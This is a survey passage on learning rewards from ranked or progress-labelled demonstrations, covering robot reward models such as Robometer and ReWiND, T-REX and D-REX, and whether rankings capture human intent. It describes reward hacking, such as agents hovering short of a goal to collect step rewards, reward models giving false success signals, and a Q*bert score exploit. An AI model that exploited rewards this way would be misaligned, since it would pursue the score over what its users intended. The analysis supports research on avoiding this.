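*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) estimates progress from the order of frames. It draws two frames from the same successful video and uses the pairwise loss to give the later one a higher score, much as Burke and colleagues did with ultrasound images. A sigmoid turns a frame's score into $p(s)$, the predicted probability that the frame is further along than the start of the video.

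These scores are reliable only near the demonstrations. In a simulated maze with 20 demonstrations, they were high in some places that the demonstrators had never visited, so always moving towards a higher score didn't necessarily lead to the goal. Yang and colleagues therefore add a classifier $D(s)$, which estimates the probability that a frame comes from a demonstration rather than from the agent:

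$$\hat r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\left[\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))\right].$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the agent close to what the demonstrators did. T-REX has no such term because it is designed to outperform the demonstrators, whereas Rank2Reward assumes that they are already optimal.

On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned to sweep every object off a table, while GAIL left 60% of them. GAIL also failed to learn to open a drawer, draw, or push an object past an obstacle, all of which Rank2Reward learned in under two hours. GAIL's reward is similar to Rank2Reward's classifier term alone, so the ranking term probably explains Rank2Reward's better results.

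Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a model to predict the progress label directly. If $o_{1:t}$ is the video up to frame $t$, $T$ is its length and $z$ is the instruction, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2.$$

The second sum uses a video of an unrelated task, for which the correct answer is 0 throughout. This teaches the model to check whether the video matches the instruction, so it can be used for many tasks.

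### Why failures have no obvious label

Suppose a robot carries a cup most of the way to a shelf and drops it. The label $t/T$ would give the last frame a 1, even though the cup is on the floor. A person could label the frames instead, but would have to decide whether the drop puts the robot back at the start or only halfway, which may depend on where the cup landed. Leaving failures out of the reward model's training data is also risky, because an agent in training fails often and the reward model has to score those failures.

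ReWiND makes artificial failures by running successful videos backwards. It stops a video at a random frame and adds some of the preceding frames in reverse order, with falling labels. For a ten-frame video that stops at the sixth frame and rewinds by three, the labels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If the robot had just gripped a cup, the result looks roughly as if the robot lost its grip.

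Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reward put failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order on 17 simulated tasks that the model hadn't trained on. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without. An earlier model, Video-Language Critic, learns to score later frames higher. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on successful demonstrations, its rewards had a correlation of 0.62 with time on new successful videos, but its correlation on the ordering test was −0.18. Evidently, a model can follow progress in successful videos and still be unable to recognise failure.

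Giving the ReWiND model the position of every frame had a similar effect. The correlation with time on successful videos rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the ordering score fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed, which is also a risk with T-REX's timing rule.

On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with the ReWiND reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the Video-Language Critic reward, it rose only from 8% to 10%. A person still had to tell the system when the robot had succeeded so that the agent could receive a bonus.

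Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used a coarser label, a single progress score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt. They too created failed examples from successful ones, by pairing a video with a different instruction or cutting it off before the robot finished. They fine-tuned vision-language models, language models that can also process images and video, on 45,000 scored attempts. In real-robot training, the larger of their two models worked better than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people.

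In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the policy trained on it. This seems to conflict with the results of Tien and colleagues, whose more accurate Reacher reward produced a worse policy. But Lee and colleagues included models from early in training and one with no reward training, so the worst models may account for much of the correlation. Their agents also started from a policy pretrained on demonstrations, so they had less opportunity to discover strange behaviour than agents trained from scratch.

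### Robometer: one network with three outputs

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing attempts. We can tell that a successful attempt was better than a failed one without knowing how much progress the failed one made, so we can include failures that have no progress labels in the comparisons.

Robometer's training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, some simulated, and from people working in kitchens. About 140,000 of these come from collections that mix successes and failures. In some other collections, the recording continues for an unpredictable time after the task is finished, which makes the label $t/T$ wrong, so Robometer uses those videos only for comparisons.

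The starting point is Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about four billion parameters. Robometer gives it an instruction and two videos during training, with a marker after each frame of the first video and one more marker at the very end. The model processes this sequence from left to right. Its internal features at a frame's marker therefore depend only on the instruction and the frames so far, while its features at the final marker depend on both videos. Small networks turn these features into three outputs, and training minimises the sum of their losses:

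$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}.$$

The progress output is a probability distribution over ten levels between 0 and 1, and its mean is the reward for that frame. The success output predicts whether the robot has finished the task. The preference output is a single number $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ is the predicted probability that the first video is better. The preference loss is the same cross-entropy that T-REX uses.

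When the trained model supplies rewards to a robot, it needs only one video and doesn't use the preference output.

### Building the comparisons

Liang and colleagues build Robometer's video pairs automatically during training, so nobody has to rank them. Some pairs contain two attempts at the same task, such as an expert demonstration and a failure, or two attempts that human evaluators scored differently. Other pairs show different tasks. For these, they pick one of the two instructions, treat the matching video as better and give the other video a progress label of 0 throughout. The remaining pairs use ReWiND's method, which matches a segment of successful video with a version that rewinds partway or plays entirely in reverse.

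Robometer reduces every video to eight frames because the preference output could otherwise use length as a sign of quality, for instance if failed attempts usually ran until a time limit. This is a stricter version of T-REX's rule that both snippets must be equally long. Robometer picks a random start and end within the recording and spaces the eight frames evenly between them. In use, it repeats the calculation as the video grows and always includes the first and the current frame, so the robot still gets a reward at every step. Eight frames can miss a brief event, however, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't reliably retain particular moments in very long tasks.

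### A preference that isn't a sum of rewards

In T-REX, the number inside the sigmoid is the difference between the two summed rewards, so T-REX can lower its loss only by changing the rewards. Robometer computes $x$ with a separate small network, so its preference loss can be close to zero even if its progress output rates the worse video higher. The comparisons influence the reward only by changing the internal features that all the outputs share. A feature that separates a dropped cup from a placed one may also improve the progress output, but the preference loss doesn't force that output to use it.

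The progress labels fix the scale of the reward, which T-REX's loss leaves arbitrary. They also cap it at 1, so a robot that does a task better than any demonstration scores no higher than one that completes it. Robometer therefore isn't designed to extrapolate beyond the demonstrations, as T-REX is. The cap hardly matters for putting a bowl on a table, but it would matter for a task like HalfCheetah, where faster is always better.

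Liang and colleagues also tried a Bradley-Terry loss, for which the model scores each video without access to the other. The rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.33 with this loss and 0.64 with the normal one. They argue that the model compares videos better when it can attend to both at once. This result doesn't show how well T-REX's loss would have worked, because the Bradley-Terry version predicted a video's score separately from its frame rewards, while T-REX sums the frame rewards to get the score.

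### Testing on new robots and rooms

For their main test, Liang and colleagues recorded new videos at three institutions. Several of the robots, rooms and camera angles were absent from the training data, and none of the models they compared had trained on these recordings. The paper's text gives 976 trajectories, but its breakdown adds up to 571.

The first measure in the table is the correlation between reward and time in successful videos. The second is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of attempts that the final reward ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. GVL prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5 mini, to estimate progress from shuffled frames. Robo-Dopamine is a progress model that normally also takes a picture of the goal as input, but it was tested here without one.

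| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ordering of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 14% in rank correlation and a relative improvement of 32% in telling successful attempts from suboptimal ones. The 32% matches the ordering score of 0.66 in the paper's text, compared with 0.50 for the better RoboReward model, but the paper's tables give 0.64, which would make the improvement 28%.

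About two thirds of Robometer's lead over RoboReward in ordering comes from its data, since the lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.05 when Robometer trained on RoboReward's data. But Robometer's design helps it use the larger dataset, because a model that learns only from progress labels would have to leave out the unlabelled failures. The ReWiND result also suggests that data alone isn't enough, because its much smaller network, which builds on fixed image and text features, learned almost nothing about quality from the same million videos.

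### What the preference loss adds

Liang and colleagues trained versions of Robometer without comparisons to isolate their effect. They tested these versions on the new recordings and on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks. The LIBERO-90 results come from versions trained on a much smaller dataset containing only other LIBERO tasks.

| Training | Time, new recordings | Ordering, new recordings | Ordering, LIBERO-90 |
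| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Progress and preference, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Progress and preference, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The correlation with time barely changes on the new recordings, while the ordering score doubles. The average gap in final reward between successes and failures quadruples, from 0.08 to 0.32. Progress labels are enough for the model to learn what success looks like, but the comparisons make it much better at distinguishing success from failure.

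More than half of the improvement on the new recordings came before the model trained on any failed attempts. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues removed one type of comparison at a time. The ordering score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.56 without pairs of different tasks, and to 0.59 without pairs of better and worse attempts. Artificial failures therefore contributed more than real ones, perhaps because Robometer can make them from any successful video.

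There is also some evidence that the reward gets most of what the model learns from comparisons through the shared features. When the preference output directly compared attempts of different quality, it picked the better one 82.5% of the time. The reward's ordering score of 0.64 is about as good, since it means that 82% of pairs are ranked correctly if there are no ties.

### Robots trained on the reward

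Liang and colleagues next used Robometer to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy. They kept π0 fixed and trained a small second policy to choose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. On a task of taking a bowl out of a dish rack, success rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

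The paper's figure of 2.5 times RoboReward's success rate averages the ratios from these results, 1.5 on the first task and 3.5 on the second. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the first task was 17 successes against 11.

RoboReward failed mainly by rewarding the wrong behaviour. It often gave the top score when the robot picked up something other than the bowl, and the system then ended the attempt and counted it as a success. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward signalled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were wrong. All 18 of Robometer's were correct. The test was harder for RoboReward because Lee and colleagues designed the model to score finished attempts, and here it had to score unfinished ones.

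Rewarding an agent for progress at every step can bring back the survival bonus that affected T-REX. The agent can keep collecting nearly the full reward by hovering just short of the goal, because the reward stops when it finishes. To prevent this in the bowl task, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward at every step until the robot succeeded. Progress is never above 1, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

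Robometer also helped robots learn from recordings. In offline reinforcement learning on a mixture of good and failed demonstrations, policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 times as often as the best baseline, averaged over two tasks. Liang and colleagues also used several methods to pick useful stretches from unlabelled recordings, then fine-tuned a policy on each selection. The policy fine-tuned on Robometer's selection succeeded 4.5 times as often as the best baseline, again averaged over two tasks.

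In most of these tests, the agent had little freedom to exploit the reward, because it steered a fixed policy or learned from a fixed set of recordings. The exception was a simulation in which agents learned from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. They learned faster with the full version of Robometer than with the versions without preferences or without failures. But a robot has few ways to appear to close a drawer without closing it, so reward misidentification may be more of a problem on other tasks. Liang and colleagues warn that the model can't detect forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect.

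### Counting completed steps

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, deal with failures by redefining progress. They divide each task into $P$ phases and each phase $p$ into $N_p$ steps. If $c_p(t)$ is the number of steps in phase $p$ that the robot has completed by time $t$ and hasn't since undone, progress is the average completed share of the phases:

$$\text{progress}(t) = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{c_1(t)}{N_1} + \dots + \frac{c_P(t)}{N_P}\right).$$

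Suppose moving a cup has two phases, each with two steps: reach and grip, then carry and place. A robot that has carried the cup to the shelf scores 0.75. If it drops the cup there and only the reaching step still counts, the score falls to 0.25. Failures now have a definite label, but someone has to write out the steps for every task.

The dataset contains 124,354 simulated attempts by an existing robot policy at 85 tasks, and 69% of them failed. For 29,500 attempts at 50 of the tasks, a Gemini model labelled progress and described what went wrong, and software and people checked the results. On a sample, its labels agreed with a human reference 82.2% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels without pairwise comparisons.

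Its average error in predicted progress was 0.096, compared with 0.254 for the better RoboReward model and 0.341 for Robometer. This is weak evidence about which training signal is better, because the new model had trained on other attempts at the same 50 tasks and the others had not. Robometer also learned to predict elapsed time in successful videos, which is different from completed steps. When Zhao and colleagues trained on only ten tasks, the error across all 50 rose to 0.176, still lower than RoboReward's, but all the tasks come from the same simulator.

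Zhao and colleagues used PPO to improve a policy that succeeded 38.0% of the time on five tasks. They rewarded it for predicted success at the end and for the change in predicted progress, so moving back and forth earned nothing overall. This reward raised success to 40.0%, slightly less than the 40.8% that PPO reached with only the simulator's signal of success or failure. When they also penalised predicted mistakes, such as losing a grip, success reached 50.6%. The reward model with mistake labels had a slightly larger progress error than the one without them (0.096 against 0.086), so more accurate progress estimates don't explain the gain.

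### Ranked logs of a software agent

T-REX's original loss is still used where recordings are few and easy to summarise. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) applied it at IBM to language-model agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. These agents examine one component after another until they identify the cause.

They collected 819 logged diagnoses of 12 incidents. A language model scored each diagnosis against the known cause and chain of faults, and these scores determined the ranking. One version of the reward network takes as input whether the agent currently considers each component normal, a cause of the failure, or affected by it, along with the component the agent examines next. Another version uses distances between components in the system, so it can apply to systems with different components. No version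 reads the logs themselves.

An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then learned a policy from the logs and the T-REX reward. The policy guides the language model by suggesting components in the prompt, removing unpromising ones from the agent's list or changing their order. Yang and colleagues tested the agents 15 times on each of six other incidents. Agents with guidance from the T-REX reward had the best average ranks. Guidance from behavioural cloning, or from a reward only for finding the right cause, did about as well as no guidance. Removing unpromising components also reduced the text that the agent had to read, from 439,000 to 305,000 tokens (word fragments) in the version based on distances.

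The comparison with the simpler reward doesn't isolate the effect of T-REX's loss, because the ranking also used the judge's score for the chain of faults. The ranking therefore contained more information about each diagnosis than the reward for finding the cause. The judge also needed the correct answers, which a company would have for past incidents but not for a new one. T-REX needs these answers only while it learns the reward, so the resulting policy can guide an agent through an incident whose cause is still unknown.

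## What a ranking reveals about intent

In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues say they extrapolate a user's "underlying intent" beyond the best demonstration, requiring only that the demonstrator has an internal goal. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps unsuccessfully, to maximise the true reward. In the lecture slides *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown contrasts behavioural cloning, which predicts what a person would do, with IRL, which looks for the reason.

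For an agent to learn and carry out someone's intent in this way, four things have to be true:

1. A reward function on observations can express the intent.
2. The ranking agrees with the intent.
3. Among the reward functions that fit the ranking, the network learns one that stays correct beyond the demonstrations.
4. The trained policy stays in situations where the learned reward is correct.

### Goals that a sum of rewards can't express

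T-REX gives each observation a reward and adds the rewards up, so it can't represent some goals. Suppose a cleaning robot has two hours, and its owner wants it to spend one in the kitchen and one in the bathroom. Its camera shows only which room it is in. Let an hour in the kitchen earn $k$ and an hour in the bathroom earn $b$. The owner prefers one hour in each room to two in the kitchen, so $k + b > 2k$, which means $b > k$. The owner also prefers one hour in each to two in the bathroom, which means $k > b$. No values of $k$ and $b$ satisfy both, so more comparisons from the owner would not help.

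The problem disappears if the observation also shows which rooms are already clean. Breakout is an easy case because the screen shows which bricks the player has broken. Seaquest is harder when the screen is masked, because the player may decide to surface based on an oxygen meter that the mask hides from the network.

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, warns against treating preferences and rewards as interchangeable. T-REX depends on treating them this way, and a low training loss doesn't justify doing so outside the ranked examples.

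### Separating goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate an agent's preferences from its errors. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

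Take a Breakout novice who always reacts late when the ball comes down on the left. At least four explanations fit this player's behaviour perfectly:

- The novice wants to clear bricks but reacts slowly on the left.
- The novice wants nothing and moves out of habit. Here $R$ is zero and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
- The novice wants to make exactly these movements and does so flawlessly. The reward is 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 for any other.
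- The novice wants to lose and is terrible at losing.

The last explanation reverses both the reward and the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Applying it to the reversed reward gives $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so reversing both parts of any explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged.

More observation doesn't necessarily help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy and how the environment works. Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can reveal what it wants, but a suboptimal agent's planner might produce any behaviour in any of them. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy a learner chooses, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

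### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

Any program that explains the novice's behavior by specifying a planner and a reward can also produce the policy, with a few extra lines that apply the planner to the reward. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanations that the novice wants exactly these movements and that the novice wants nothing each add only a few lines to that shortest program, so both are nearly as short as possible.

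A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include that difference.

"Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" proves that the degenerate explanations are simple in any "reasonable" programming language, but only conjectures that the realistic one is more complex. The problem with the reversed explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture, because that explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the true one. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its exact opposite.

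T-REX doesn't search over short programs, so this result doesn't predict what its network will learn. But it does mean that separating goals from mistakes requires something besides behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues cite the result, accept that observations alone aren't enough, and offer rankings as a way to reduce the ambiguity.

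### What each source of ranking adds

The ranking can come from a judge, from the order in which a learner made its attempts, or from D-REX's noise levels. The table shows which explanations of the novice's play each source rules out if we trust the ranking.

| Explanation | Judge's ranking | Later attempts are better | Noisier copies are worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to clear bricks, reacts late | Fits | Fits | Fits |
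| Wants nothing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Wants to lose, is bad at it | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Wants exactly these movements | Ruled out for equally long games | Fits | Fits |

A judge's ranking of a novice's games can rule out the explanation that the reward is 1 for each movement the novice makes. Under that reward, two equally long games have the same return, so neither can rank above the other.

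A ranking by time doesn't eliminate it, because a learner's later attempts contain more of its final habits, whether or not those habits help.

The noise assumption doesn't eliminate it either. Suppose a clone copies the novice perfectly for 1,000 steps and there are four possible actions. At noise level $\epsilon$, its expected return under the reward for copying is $1{,}000(1 - 0.75\epsilon)$. This is 1,000 without noise, 625 at a noise level of 0.5 and 250 when every action is random. A reward for doing whatever the demonstrator does therefore satisfies D-REX's assumption exactly. (D-REX's network scores observations instead of actions, but consecutive frames reveal many of the actions.)

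We still have to trust all three sources. If we reverse every label and the sign of every reward, the T-REX loss stays the same, so a judge who secretly reversed the ranking would produce exactly the opposite reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to ranking because ranking is also behaviour. But trusting someone to recognise the better of two games is much easier than trusting a novice to play well. T-REX can exceed its demonstrators when people are better at judging play than at playing.

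### A driver who rides the brake

The weakness of the noise assumption is easiest to see with a constant mistake. Suppose D-REX clones a driver who always keeps a foot lightly on the brake. Each second, the clone either presses the brake or releases it. Noise replaces some of these choices with random ones, so the braking becomes irregular. A second counts as *steady braking* if the brake is on and was also on in the second before.

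Without noise, nearly every second counts as steady braking. At a noise level of 0.5, the brake is on 75% of the time, so about 56% of seconds count. With fully random actions, 25% of seconds do. Noise also affects the steering. Suppose the car stays in its lane for 100, 60 and 20 seconds of a 100-second drive at these three noise levels, and the true reward is 1 for each second in the lane and −0.2 for each second of steady braking.

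As in the walking example, the learner starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, here of size 0.001. It gives a weight of 0.08 to lane-keeping and 0.075 to steady braking.

| Drive | Seconds in lane | Steady braking | True return | Learned return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clone, no noise | 100 | 100 | 80 | 15.5 |
| Clone, noise level 0.5 | 60 | 56 | 48.8 | 9.0 |
| Clone, all actions random | 20 | 25 | 15 | 3.5 |
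| Good driver | 100 | 5 | 99 | 8.4 |

D-REX's assumption holds in this example because the true return falls as noise increases, but the learned reward is still badly wrong. It ranks the good driver below a clone that chooses half its actions at random, and an agent trained on it would learn to ride the brake. This happens because noise reduces brake-riding while making the driving worse overall, and D-REX learns only from the overall ranking.

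A reward for lane-keeping alone puts the three clone runs in the right order, so the network doesn't have to reward braking. But training gives weight to anything that becomes rarer as noise increases, including braking. With further training of this linear reward, the weight on braking settles at a little over three quarters of the weight on lane-keeping.

Suppose a judge ranks three equally long drives by the original driver. The driver rides the brake throughout all three, so braking cancels out of every comparison and its weight stays at zero. The agent then has no reason either to ride the brake or to avoid it. If the judge also ranks a drive by someone who rarely brakes, and puts it first, the weight on braking becomes negative. The judge can convey this preference only if the set contains a drive without the habit.

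The driver may also have a good reason for braking, such as a nervous passenger who wants to go slowly. In that case, the D-REX reward is closer to the driver's goal. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so D-REX can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a goal.

### Learning the mistakes as well

Some researchers try to learn people's errors and preferences together. Filan (2020) interviewed the AI researcher Rohin Shah about one such method, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe an earlier version of it as a promising first attempt. The method starts with a flexible model of planning that is close to noisy rationality, in which people usually choose better actions but sometimes slip, and then adjusts the model to fit a systematically irrational agent. This starting point is a normative assumption, though weaker than treating all mistakes as random.

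Work from 2026 on learning from imperfect behaviour relies on other assumptions, such as that each demonstrator falls short by no more than a stated amount, or that the learner settles into a particular pattern of choices.

*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* gives a fairly pessimistic assessment of this line of work. It notes that most methods treat people as near-optimal at some stage, and that modelling their errors seems very difficult whether researchers specify the errors or learn them. Nobody can fully check a model of someone's errors without already knowing what that person wanted.

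Commentary on AI alignment from around 2019 argued that an agent has to detect people's mistakes to outperform them using only their demonstrations. An agent that treats every mistake as part of the goal ends up imitating the demonstrators. Some commentators considered this acceptable, while others thought it might still be unsafe. T-REX does not have to model the mistakes because a judge compares the results. D-REX has no such judge, so the objection applies fully to it.

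### When judges want different things

A judge's ranking can also fail to match any one person's intent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell discusses this in the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* and uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but the learner can't observe, such as who is judging. With hidden context, preference learning combines judgements as a *Borda count* does, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. The result depends on how often an option wins and very little on how much the outcome matters to each judge.

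Suppose five people compare a fast drive with a slow one. Three prefer the fast drive by 1 point each, and two find it frightening and prefer the slow one by 10 points each. On average, the fast drive is 3.4 points worse. But 60% of the labels favour it, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the fast drive's predicted return is about 0.4 higher. Taking a majority vote, as Brown and colleagues did with the Mechanical Turk labels, would hide the disagreement completely.

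One person's judgements can also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Someone might rank the same twelve videos differently on another day, and T-REX would then learn a different reward function.

### Beyond the ranked examples

Even an honest and consistent ranking doesn't determine what the network learns. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues say that ranking lets them identify features "correlated with rankings" that can extrapolate beyond the demonstrations. That accurately describes what the loss does, but those features may not be the ones the demonstrator cared about, in which case reward misidentification occurs.

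*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of how closely the preferences implied by a reward function match a domain expert's. This comes closer to testing intent than a comparison with a game score does, because the expert's judgement is the standard. But agreement on one set of trajectories doesn't guarantee agreement on the behaviour of a newly trained agent, which the expert would also have to judge.

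The fourth condition is also hard for T-REX to meet, because an agent that improves on the demonstrations usually leaves the situations they cover.

### Game score and intention

In the main T-REX experiments on Atari, Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by their true score and judged the agents by the same score, so the goal was a sum of rewards and the ranking matched it perfectly. The experiments tested whether the network could extrapolate and whether an agent could use the learned reward, but they couldn't test whether a reward function can express people's intentions or whether people's rankings reflect those intentions.

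In these Atari experiments, the ranker used the game score, a hand-written reward that the learner didn't have. Brown and colleagues reasonably reply that the learner still has to infer why some demonstrations are better. Twelve demonstrations can be ordered in 479,001,600 ways, so the ranking contains at most 29 bits of information about the score, and the network has to turn this into a reward for every screen. The result is impressive as reward learning, but it doesn't show that the method works when nobody has a score.

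Most of the demonstrators were partly trained PPO agents, whose only training goal was the score. The human demonstrators may have had other goals, but their games were also ranked by score. The Mechanical Turk workers read a description of each game's goal before they compared videos. Neither paper compares the learned reward with a person's own account of what they were trying to do.

A game's score can differ widely from what a player intends. The Q\*bert trick of repeatedly luring the enemy off the edge earns many points, which might delight a player who wants a high score, but one who wants to finish the pyramid would probably call it a failure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that games are appealing benchmarks because progress is easy to measure. It also defines alignment as acting on the user's intentions, which a score measures only when the user wants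 points.

Other results support Brown and colleagues' use of the word "intent". In Space Invaders, a cleared screen gets a high reward, as we would expect if the method inferred a goal from attempts that fell short of it. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the method extended a trend in the demonstrations, because in a task like this the trend leads toward the goal.

### Whose intent the reward contains

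When a judge supplies the ranking, the learned reward reflects the judge's preferences, whatever the demonstrators wanted. In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX learned good reward functions from 20 ranked random attempts. A random policy has no goal, so the information about the task's goal must have come from the ranking.

Sestini and colleagues motivate TROFI with the example of gameplay recorded from human players of varying skill. Some of those players might be racing to finish while others explore the map. If a developer ranks the recordings by speed, the learned reward will favor speed, and the explorers' games will count as bad. That is fine if the developer wants an agent that races, but the ranking doesn't show what the explorers intended.

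D-REX can infer the goal only from the demonstrator's behaviour and the noise assumption. Even if it infers the demonstrator's intention perfectly, that might not be the right goal for the agent. A human driver may intend to arrive as early as possible, while a self-driving car's passenger wants a comfortable ride and other road users want to be safe. Someone has to decide whose preferences count, and choosing who ranks the demonstrations makes that decision implicitly.

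### The same loss in language models

Developers of language models commonly train reward models with the same pairwise loss. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

T-REX scores each demonstration in a comparison by adding up the rewards of its observations, while reward models trained on compared responses usually give each complete response a single score. The people who compare responses are judging a model's output, not inferring what an earlier demonstrator meant, so the reward more obviously represents their own preferences. With many judges, hidden context becomes a serious concern.

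During policy training, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's responses become too different from those of the original model, which T-REX doesn't do. The penalty helps keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, but it also limits how far the policy can move towards better responses. RLHF Book describes a remaining problem as *objective mismatch*. Developers train the reward model to predict which response people prefer, but they need a reward that produces a good policy, and more accurate predictions don't guarantee that.
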